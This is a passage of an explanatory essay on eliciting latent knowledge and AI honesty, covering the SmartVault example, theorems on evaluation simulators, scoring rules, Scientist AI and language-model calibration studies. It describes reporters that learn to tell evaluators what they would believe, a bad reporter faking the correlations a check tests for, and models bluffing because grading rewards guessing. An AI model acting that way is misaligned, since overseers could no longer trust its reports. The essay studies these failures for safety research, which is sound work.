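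The SmartVault may not fit the third assumption, because the reporter's answer helps determine where the diamond ends up. The owner runs a plan if the reporter says the diamond will be safe and rejects it otherwise. Asking what *would* happen if the plan ran might avoid this problem. Richens and Everitt expect their theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment, and Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan.

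It is also debatable whether the theorem is about beliefs at all. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent's policies carry the same information as an approximate causal model, and Friedl and colleagues treat that model as what the agent believes. The theorem constrains only the model implied by the agent's choices. For a neural network, that model could in principle differ from whatever a researcher would find by examining its internal activations.

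### Rewarding true answers when the evaluator can err

A reward for true answers favours the agent's best guess, as it did with the operator's labels in the SmartVault. Friedl and colleagues apply this to the referee by having an infallible video assistant referee (VAR) check every call after the match. After an "offside" report, the trusting referee expects to earn 0.993 for calling offside and 0.007 for calling onside. The suspicious referee expects 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the linesmen report. Both therefore say what they believe. The reviews should also give the suspicious referee a reason to correct his model, since he will find that he is wrong whenever he overrules the linesmen.

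Usually the evaluator has to guess as well. Friedl and colleagues add a variable *E* for the evaluator's verdict, and the agent now earns 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the VAR's only camera stands at an angle from which offside players on the far wing tend to look onside. The linesmen report that a player on the far wing is offside. The trusting referee gives this a probability of 0.993, but he also knows that the VAR will rule "onside" with a probability of, say, 0.8. His expected reward is 0.2 for calling offside and 0.8 for calling onside, so he maximises it by making the call he believes to be false.

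Random mistakes don't have this effect unless they are very common. If the VAR saw every position correctly but pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, calling offside would earn about 0.894 on average and calling onside about 0.106.

Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict would differ from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in training is dishonest (Theorem 5.1). They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, which is like the human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human.

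An agent counts as dishonest if it gives one dishonest answer, so a single badly placed camera is enough for the theorem, though the agent might still be honest about everything else. The theorem also assumes that the agent exploits all available reward, but a real model may never learn to exploit a mistake that it encounters only a few times in training.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about bad labels, because a training method that already favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect should tolerate a small number of errors. They estimate that a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples could cope with any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. To keep errors rare, they suggest penalising an answer only when the human evaluator is confident that some alternative is clearly better, and training an AI critic to point out how the evaluator might be wrong. The critic can often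 leave the evaluator undecided without doing harm, provided enough clear cases remain.

Even perfect labels don't distinguish an honest agent from an evaluation simulator. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an AI learns to judge computer code from an engineer who labels every training example correctly. An honest agent and a simulator would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. More generally, Theorem 5.2 shows that a training method may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the method doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well in training.

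Greater capability does not prevent this. An evaluation simulator can have a perfect model of the world, so that its best guesses are all true, and still give the answer the evaluator would reach. The coincidence theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that a capable agent with enough information has the right answer.

However, the theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator. It doesn't establish how likely that is, and it doesn't cover methods that prefer one agent to another on grounds other than behaviour. Christiano and colleagues examined several such methods, including penalising complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor's model, so the translator might well be simpler. But a larger predictor can need a more complicated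 translation, while the human's model stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the simulator becomes simpler than the translator and the penalty favours it. They found counterexamples to their other proposals too, though some looked less decisive, and they regarded the problem as open.

### Questions the model has no variable for

All these results assume that the agent and the people asking have the same variables. If the agent's model has no variable *Y*, then Pᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) is undefined, and no answer about *Y* counts as honest or dishonest. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it hard even to define ELK for an AI that conceives of the world very differently from us.

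Christiano and colleagues imagine, for example, an AI that makes long-term predictions from its own principles of sociology, without representing what any individual wants or believes. A reporter asked what a particular voter believes would have no variable to look up. The AI could still predict what she would say, so the reporter might give that prediction instead. They worry most about messier mismatches, where parts of a network correspond to no concept a person would recognise.

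One repair is to define the missing variable *Y* as a function *g* of the agent's own variables *V*. The probability that *Y* = *y* is then the total probability of all the values of *V* for which *g*(*V*) = *y*, and the definition of an honest answer works as before. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes such a translation, in which each human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's features. This keeps the mathematics manageable but rules out translations that are easy to imagine. For example, Christiano and colleagues mention a translator that detects a diamond by testing whether two of the predictor's variables are equal, which no weighted sum of the two can do.

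Whoever chooses *g* also decides which answers count as honest. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. Someone asks it whether this is the same chair she was sitting on a minute ago. Nothing in the fields has stayed the same, but Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say "yes", because "the same chair" is how she explains why it looks as it did before. If somebody had swapped the chair for a matched copy, telling her that nothing had happened to the chair would be plainly wrong. So the right *g* has to distinguish between these two explanations of why the chair looks the same, and a list of which bits of matter are where is not enough.

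Choosing the translation is even harder if the agent's own concept is mistaken. A player can be offside only if he is closer to the goal line than the second-last opponent, usually a defender because the goalkeeper is usually the last. Suppose a referee has learned the rule wrongly and compares the attacker with the last opponent instead. An attacker receives a pass while standing between the defenders and the goalkeeper. The referee sees exactly where everyone is and calls "onside".

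On one reading, he has a false belief about offside, and "onside" is his honest answer. Friedl and colleagues' framework allows only this reading, since his variable and ours are assumed to be the same. On another reading, what he calls "offside" is a different property, and he is right that the attacker doesn't have it. A translator could then ignore his word, apply the real rule to the players' positions in his model, and answer "offside". That answer is true and follows from what he believes about the positions, though he would deny it.

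## A probable theft, and the choice between best guess and probability

A predictor can share all our concepts, model the world accurately and still be unsure. Suppose it gives a 0.3 chance that a thief will tamper with the camera and take the diamond while the SmartVault carries out a plan. Its best guess is "no tampering", so that is the honest answer by Friedl and colleagues' definition. But an owner who runs every plan like this one will lose the diamond three times in ten.

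### What a missed theft costs

Whether she can ignore a 0.3 chance depends on the stakes. Suppose she loses 100 if she misses a theft and 1 if she raises a false alarm, and let *p* be the predictor's probability of tampering. If she does nothing, her expected loss is 100*p*. If she raises the alarm, it is 1 − *p*, because she loses 1 only when nothing was wrong. Raising the alarm has the lower expected loss when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/101 (about 0.99%). At 0.3, the expected loss is 30 for doing nothing and 0.7 for raising the alarm.

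A best guess on a yes-or-no question only changes at 0.5, far too late for this owner. She hears "no" at 0.001 and also at 0.3, and she should act differently in the two cases. To see what this costs her, suppose she considers 1,000 plans. The predictor accurately gives 0.001 to tampering for 900 of them and 0.3 for the other 100. The best guess is "no" for every plan. Her expected costs are:

- If she trusts every "no", she misses about 31 thefts, which cost 3,090.
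- If she raises the alarm every time, she has about 969 false alarms, which cost 969.
- If she sees the probabilities and raises the alarm only for the 100 risky plans, she pays 70 for false alarms and 90 for missed thefts, or 160 in total.

With only best guesses to go on, she does better to ignore the reporter and always raise the alarm.

One fix is to make the training reward reflect how bad each error is for her, with a penalty of 100 for a wrong "no" and 1 for a wrong "yes". The reporter then does best by answering "tampering" whenever *p* is above 1/101. She gets the decision she wants, but the answer no longer shows what the predictor believes, and an owner with a cheaper diamond would need a different reporter.

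She can also learn about the probability by asking for a best guess about a combined event. Suppose she has a coin that lands heads 49.5% of the time, whatever happens in the vault, and asks, "Will the coin land heads, or will someone tamper with the camera, or both?" The probability of "yes" is *p* + 0.495(1 − *p*), which is above one half exactly when *p* is above 1/101. An honest best guess is therefore "yes" if *p* is 0.3 and "no" if *p* is 0.001. With a series of different coins, she could narrow *p* down as far as she liked. So a reporter that answers *every* question with an honest best guess also reveals the predictor's credences, provided the predictor can represent the combined events. But few owners would think of asking about coins, and it would be simpler to let the reporter state the number.

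### A hundred sensors and a lottery

A set of best guesses can also be inconsistent. Suppose the SmartVault has 100 sensors, and the predictor gives each a 0.99 chance of working, independently of the others. If the owner asks about any one sensor, an honest reporter answers "working". But the probability that all of them work is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If she asks "Do all the sensors work?", the honest answer is therefore "no", and the 101 answers cannot all be true.

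The answer also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she asks how many sensors are faulty, the best guess is "one", with a probability of 0.370, ahead of "none" at 0.366. If she asks for a complete list of which sensors work and which don't, the best guess is that all 100 work. That list has a probability of 0.366, while each list with exactly one faulty sensor has a probability of only 0.0037. So a reporter that honestly gives its best guess lists every sensor as working, but answers "no" when asked whether they all work.

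The predictor's credences of 0.99 and 0.37 are consistent. The contradiction appears only when the reporter turns them into flat assertions.

Philosophers know this problem as the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. If that is enough to believe that a ticket will lose, then a ticket holder can believe it of ticket 1, of ticket 2 and so on up to ticket 1,000. Put together, these beliefs say that no ticket will win, yet everyone knows that one will. Asking for more confidence doesn't help, because for any threshold below certainty there is a lottery big enough to recreate the problem. (The sensors are even closer to a related puzzle, the preface paradox, in which an author believes each sentence of her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere.)

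Kyburg responded by denying that someone who rationally believes two claims must also believe both of them together. Others deny that a high probability short of certainty is enough for belief, or give up outright belief and talk only of probabilities. Friedl and colleagues' definition puts them on Kyburg's side in practice, since it tests each answer separately and doesn't require the answers to be consistent with each other. It even permits the reporter to name any ticket when asked which one will win, because all of them tie for the highest probability, although the only honest answer to whether that ticket will win is "no".

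If an owner reads a hundred reports of "working" and concludes that all her sensors are working, her conclusion is probably false by the predictor's estimate. She also can't treat a contradiction between answers as a sign of dishonesty. If she trained the reporter to keep its yes-or-no answers consistent, she would be training it to answer at least one question with something other than its best guess.

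### One sampled world at a time

Christiano and colleagues don't commit to either form of answer. In their Game of Life example, the direct translator gives a total probability, which is a credence. Elsewhere in the same work, they describe a reporter that doesn't give probabilities.

That description is in an appendix that specifies the predictor as a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that represents its data with a list of hidden numbers, in this case describing a possible state of the world. One part of the predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions and produces a probability distribution over such states. A second part also takes the later footage and produces an updated distribution, and a third turns a state into footage. Training rewards the predictor for accounting for the footage and penalises it when the two distributions differ. To train the reporter, the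 designers draw a single state at random from the updated distribution and ask a question about the world it describes, which the reporter answers for that world only.

If the predictor gives tampering a 0.3 chance, about 30% of the states it produces will contain tampering, and a perfect translator will answer "yes" for those and "no" for the rest. A single answer is then neither a credence nor a best guess. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, a "yes" would be dishonest, though it correctly describes the sampled state. But the owner can draw many states for the same plan and count the "yes" answers. In 1,000 draws, about 30% of the answers should be "yes", with a typical error of 1.4 percentage points. Small risks need more draws, because if the chance of tampering is 0.01, 100 draws will contain no tampering about 37% of the time.

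This method requires each state to settle the question. A predictor's states only have to account for footage, so if a fake looks the same as the diamond, a state could leave open which of them is on the pedestal. The reporter would then have to handle uncertainty within a single state, and the owner would again have to choose between a best guess and a probability.

Definite answers also suit Christiano and colleagues' plan to penalise only answers that are clearly worse than some alternative. Suppose the reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room, and it stays. Christiano and colleagues ask whether that answer is worse than 90%. One outcome can't show which answer was better, since unlikely things happen. But if the reporter answers "gone" about a sampled state in which the later footage clearly shows the diamond in place, the human can confidently penalise that answer.

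Sampled answers can also reveal a human simulator, because they preserve relationships between events that best guesses hide. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, some plans repeatedly access the same memory location, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering and, independently, a 1% chance that the SmartVault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe in about half the forecasts. A person who doesn't understand how the memory access corrupts the camera thinks that, when the diamond looks safe, tampering and a safe diamond are equally likely explanations and both together are very unlikely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time. They would coincide about 6% of the time if they were independent, and the direct translator's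 answers show no such departure from independence.

Training could penalise reporters whose answers have this odd negative correlation. But if the reporter gave the predictor's best guess, it would answer "no" to both questions for all of these plans, leaving no correlation to measure. The check isn't secure even with sampled answers. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a bad reporter could work out which correlations the check tests for and fake them.

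### Four readings of a question

Friedl and colleagues considered credences as a target and decided against them. They distinguish four readings of a question, which can lead to very different answers. For example, a vault holds ten diamonds, and the predictor gives a 0.3 chance that a thief will take all ten and a 0.7 chance that he will take none. The owner asks how many diamonds will be there tomorrow.

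| What the question asks for | Answer |
|---|---|
| A number the predictor believes to be right | None, if belief requires more confidence than 0.7 |
| The predictor's credence in each number | 0.7 for ten, 0.3 for zero |
| The expected number | Seven |
| The predictor's best guess | Ten |

The expected number would suit an insurer, who covers many such vaults and cares about the average, but the predictor assigns zero probability to that number being correct for this vault.

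Friedl and colleagues choose the best guess because they think honestly asserting a fact is conceptually clearer than honestly reporting a credence, and more relevant to today's language models, whose replies to people are ordinary assertions.

The first reason is fair for a single question with a fixed set of answers, since it is clear what asserting the most probable one means. It is weaker for the hundred sensors, where the most probable answer changes with the wording. The second reason also has limits, because "there is a 30% chance of tampering" is an ordinary assertion too, and a language model can produce it as easily as "no". Whether the model's numbers can be trusted at all is a question for experiments. Choosing a best guess does make the theorems simpler, but that doesn't make it the more useful answer for an owner who loses 100 times as much from a missed theft as from a false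 alarm.

### Rewards for stating a probability

If the owner wants credences, she needs a reward that makes it worthwhile to state them accurately. Rewarding true answers favours the best guess instead. Forecasters have used a better method since 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed it for grading weather forecasts. In its simplest form, the forecaster states a probability *r* for an event and loses (1 − *r*)² if the event happens or *r*² if it doesn't.

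If the forecaster's own credence is *p*, the loss it expects is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *r*, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when *r* = *p*. So the forecaster minimizes its expected loss by stating the probability it believes. With *p* = 0.3, its expected loss is 0.21 if it states 0.3, 0.25 if it states 0.5, and 0.30 if it states 0.

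Squaring the distance is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between *r* and the outcome (1 or 0), a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 would expect to lose 0.3 + 0.4*r*. It would minimize that loss by stating 0, so the owner would again get a best guess, written as a number.

A scoring rule is called strictly proper if stating one's true credence is the only way to get the best expected score. The Brier score is one of many such rules, and they differ in how heavily they penalize each mistake, which matters for rare disasters. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.01 but states 0.001 adds only 0.000081 to its expected loss, about 1/500 of what it would add by believing 0.3 but stating 0.5. Yet the first mistake can move the stated risk from one side of the owner's threshold to the other. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster loses −ln(*q*) if it gave probability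 *q* to what happened, and the first mistake adds about a sixth as much expected loss as the second. Training with the logarithmic score therefore pushes a network with limited capacity much harder to get small probabilities right.

All of this still requires someone to observe the outcome. Suppose the owner instead grades the reporter by an evaluator's verdict, and the fake is so good that the evaluator would find tampering only 2% of the time. By the same algebra, the reporter then scores best by stating 0.02, whatever it believes about the diamond, which makes it an evaluation simulator that outputs a probability.

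Friedl and colleagues add that scoring rules were designed for forecasters who already want a high score and expect to be scored. In ELK, the owner also wants honest answers after training, when there is no score. Training therefore has to shape what the reporter tries to do, and a well-chosen scoring rule can't guarantee that.

### Can a score elicit the best guess?

Friedl and colleagues also mention a theorem that seems to count against their own choice of target. According to them, Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that no scoring rule elicits the mode of a distribution, or best guess. Yet a reward for true answers did elicit the referee's best guess.

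Heinrich's theorem must concern quantities that vary continuously, because rewarding true answers always works when there are finitely many possible answers. The two results are therefore compatible. The question of whether there was tampering has only two possible answers, and every question in the sensor example also has finitely many.

With a continuous quantity, such as the exact moment of the theft, each answer has a probability of zero. The mode is then the point where the probability is densest, but a reward for being exactly right averages zero whatever the predictor answers. The owner could reward any answer that is close enough, but then the best answer depends on the margin allowed. Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the thief will strike within one particular second at midnight, when the guards change, and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over the hour from two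 to three. The mode is at midnight. If an answer counts as right when it is within ten minutes, "midnight" earns 0.1 on average and "half past two" earns 0.3. With a margin of 30 seconds, "midnight" still earns 0.1 but "half past two" earns only 0.015. The smaller margin makes the mode the best answer here, but it would fail for another distribution with an even narrower peak. Heinrich showed that no other formula does better in general.

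Some continuous questions are still easy. In Friedl and colleagues' weather example, temperatures follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The peak of a bell curve is also its mean, which a squared penalty elicits for the same reason that the Brier score elicits a credence. The theorem matters for anyone who wants to extend the definition to times, distances or amounts of money, but it is no objection to best guesses in the vault, where the owner asks questions with a few possible answers.

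### The model's credence and a calibrated one

Even a reporter that states the predictor's credence accurately can mislead the owner, because the credence may be wrong. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being safe under each of 1,000 plans, and the diamond turns out to be safe in 700. A reporter that states 0.9 is honest, but a calibrated probability for these plans would be 0.7.

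The error increases the average Brier loss over the 1,000 plans. At 0.9, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. At 0.7, it would be 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.7.

If someone has checked what happened to the diamond, the correction is easy. The owner collects all the plans that received 0.9 and counts how many kept the diamond safe. If 70% did, she reads every later 0.9 as 0.7. But ELK is about plans where nobody can check. She could work out the correction from thefts the guards could detect and apply it to thefts they can't, but she would have to assume the predictor is equally overconfident about both. If only 20% of the harder plans that receive 0.9 keep the diamond safe, the corrected figure of 0.7 is still far too high.

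Calibration also isn't enough to make a probability useful. If 70% of all plans keep the diamond safe, a predictor that gives every plan 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the owner choose between them. The owner also wants the probabilities to differ between good plans and bad ones.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One component generates theories that could explain the available data. Another, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, so nobody has to extract a probability afterwards.

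The system weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. In the usual version, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions using these weights. Suppose two theories about the vault's wiring fit the data equally well and are equally simple. One predicts that a certain plan causes a power dip that lets the thief in with probability 0.6, and the other predicts that the lock holds. The average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't favor averaging over relying entirely on one theory, because both fit the data. A network that happened to learn the second theory would put the risk at 0.

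The same system could act as a guardrail for other AIs or for itself by blocking any action or answer whose estimated probability of harm is above a set threshold. The SmartVault's owner would set that threshold at 1/101.

Good probabilities are not enough if they are about the wrong thing, and Bengio and colleagues cite ELK on this point. A model trained on human text could be perfectly calibrated about what people will write and still repeat their lies and mistakes. It would be a human simulator, because it would predict whether someone would *say* that the diamond is safe, not whether it is safe.

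Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work out a response in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before training, another process rewrites the data so that most of it records only who claimed what. If a guard writes "diamond in place" in the log at 2 a.m., the system learns that the guard wrote this then. Whether the diamond *was* in place becomes a separate variable, which the system must consider whenever it explains the guard's entry. Nobody labels this variable, so the system learns about it from how well it helps to explain the records.

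This could still go wrong if the network treated "the diamond was in place" as meaning "a guard would write that the diamond was in place". Bengio and colleagues expect the pressure to find short explanations to prevent this, because a single fact about the diamond can explain the guard's log, an inspector's report and a sensor reading, whereas a model of what people say has to explain each one separately. They present this expectation as an assumption that needs testing. They also specify what the rewriting process must do but give no algorithm for it, so Scientist AI is still only a design.

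Bengio and colleagues use "honest" differently from Friedl and colleagues. They call a predictor honest if it approximates the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would yield from its data and starting assumptions, and doesn't adjust its answers because of the effects those answers would have. Suppose the ideal probability of tampering is 0.3, but the network lacks the computing power to work this out and treats the probability as 0.2 in everything it does. If it states 0.2, it reports its own credence exactly but misses the ideal probability. Even matching the ideal probabilities wouldn't guarantee calibration, since Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these can be wrong if there are too few data or the starting assumptions are bad.

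They most want to avoid false confidence. If an owner's threshold is about 0.01, an output below 0.005 would be falsely confident when the ideal probability is above 0.01. Under their assumptions, the share of questions with such errors shrinks to zero as computing power grows. But that share is an average over some fixed range of questions, so a planner looking for plans with low predicted risk could keep finding the exceptions. For facts that nobody could observe even in principle, such as a thief's intentions, they argue for the weaker claim that the system can tell whether the ideal probability lies inside or outside a given interval. With some margin for error, that would be enough for the owner, who only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 1/101.

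A stated probability can also become wrong because people act on it. Bengio and colleagues want a published prediction to remain correct after it has had its effects, and they note that sometimes no number satisfies this. This happens with the SmartVault if a theft has a 0.3 chance when the plan runs and no chance otherwise, and the owner cancels any plan with a stated risk above 1/101. If the system states a risk above that threshold, she cancels and the actual risk is 0; otherwise she runs the plan and the actual risk is 0.3. In such cases, they suggest publishing the number that comes closest to being consistent. If that means the smallest difference between the stated risk and the resulting one, the system would state a figure just above 1/101, which leads her to cancel but understates the danger of the plan by a factor of 30. She would learn more by asking how likely a theft would be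 *if* the plan ran, because that answer is 0.3 whatever she decides.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved ELK. Their system has to express its reasoning in sentences with probabilities attached, but they accept that a network might also hold beliefs that never appear in those sentences. It could output a probability of 0.001 for tampering when its internal state would support 0.3. They argue that their safety case still holds, because it concerns harms that require a predictor to understate the danger consistently over many questions. They expect such predictors to be rare, and their training doesn't reward becoming one. However, they exclude harms that could easily follow from a single mistaken prediction, and losing the diamond is a harm of that kind.

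## Language models asked how sure they are

The vault's owner could use a probability of 0.3 because the predictor in the example had one to report. It is an open question whether today's language models have credences. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so the probabilities it produces are about text. A model might give 0.9 to "safe" as the next word in a guard's log because guards usually write that, whatever has happened to the diamond.

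### Three measures on one question

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) sort the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence into three groups. Their example is the question of who directed *Fight Club*, to which the right answer is David Fincher. The numbers below are invented.

One way to measure a model's confidence in a claim is to write "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and look up the probability the model gives to "True" as the next token. Suppose this is 0.60. The model also gives 0.06 to other ways of agreeing, such as "true" and "Yes", 0.22 to ways of disagreeing, and 0.12 to everything else. Its confidence is 0.60 if only "True" counts, 0.66 if the other ways of agreeing count too, and 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75 if the researcher also ignores the tokens that neither agree nor disagree.

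A researcher can also just ask the model how confident it is, and it might write "95%".

The third way is to ask "Who directed Fight Club?" 100 times, letting the model pick each token at random according to its probabilities. Suppose it answers "David Fincher" 62 times, "Fincher" 18 times and "Quentin Tarantino" 20 times. The most common wording makes up 62% of the answers, but 80% of them name Fincher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method called semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning for this reason.

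The share also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the 80/20 split were between two single tokens, the leading answer would get 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at a temperature of 2.

The same model is 75%, 95% or 80% confident, depending on the method. The methods could disagree even if the model had a definite credence. A model that always gave its best guess would say "Fincher" 100 times out of 100, whether its credence was 0.51 or 0.99. A model asked repeatedly to name any French city might give twenty different answers and be certain that each was right. A stated percentage is also predicted text, so it might only show how confident people usually sound when they talk about films.

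### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They mostly used the first method. They took multiple-choice questions, paired each right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked the models whether each proposed answer was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

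Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Calibration improved when the prompt contained 20 worked examples. On short-answer questions, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't (0.5 is chance). On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.864. On a story-completion task, it scored only 0.606, and its confidence was consistently far too low. Training on four kinds of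 task raised the story-completion score to 0.853.

A model could learn to predict whether it will answer a question correctly by recognising which questions are hard for everyone, without any access to what it knows itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability that had trained on different data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so general difficulty doesn't fully explain the predictions.

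Further training can distort these probabilities. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, Kadavath and colleagues' models looked badly miscalibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. On a two-way choice, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.86.

### Measurements from 2026

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated guesser who answers at random. Even a fairly accurate model can do this badly if it is overconfident. A model that gets 75% of the questions right but always states 100% has an average Brier loss of 0.25, compared with about 0.19 for someone who picks one of four options at random and always states 25%. The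 most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

Small models do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

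Token probabilities have a different weakness, since they can change with the preceding text even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Their token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it measures how readily the model would write that answer. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability.

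Some of this change may be harmless, because a bare question invites a full sentence, and a model that is certain about Fincher may still be unlikely to start with his name. If that explained the whole change, the scores should mostly have shrunk together and kept their order, but they didn't. The AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 to 0.757 between the two contexts, while that of the stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so which of the two looked better depended on the context.

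Kim and Kang also asked the models to rate supplied answers. The models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it favoured their own wrong answers.

### Training with a scoring rule

Since a scoring rule rewards a forecaster for stating its credence, an obvious remedy is to train a language model with one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason in words, give an answer and state a confidence *q*. Let *a* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

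*a* − (*q* − *a*)².

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². Stating *q* = *p* maximizes this at *p*², so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right, together with its probability of being right.

Some scoring rules can't be combined with a reward for right answers in this way. With the logarithmic score, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it gives that answer. It would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, so it should give its best answer only when it is at least about 65% sure.

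Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence.

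| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the scoring rule nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The model that was rewarded only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier loss of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The last three figures are what it would get if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. The same pattern holds on the other tasks.

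The improvement is less impressive by other measures. The new model's Brier loss on the training task was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for a model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence in every answer. On unfamiliar tasks, the new model's stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. An owner who raises the alarm at a risk of 1% could not rely on it.

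Other ways of training confidence show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one such method, CalibSFT. When stated confidence was combined with agreement among samples, CalibSFT cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

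Damani and colleagues also trained a second network to read the first model's reasoning and answer and predict whether the answer was right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on other tasks, almost as low as that of the model that rated itself. Since a separate network can produce well-calibrated numbers, good calibration alone is weak evidence that a model is reporting its own credence.

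### Why grading encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models bluff because tests reward it. They use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above 0. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits its uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

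A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing when a model is unsure. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored, because a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

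Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Some errors of this kind arise during training, before any test. Building on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so the model can't work out the ones it failed to memorise.

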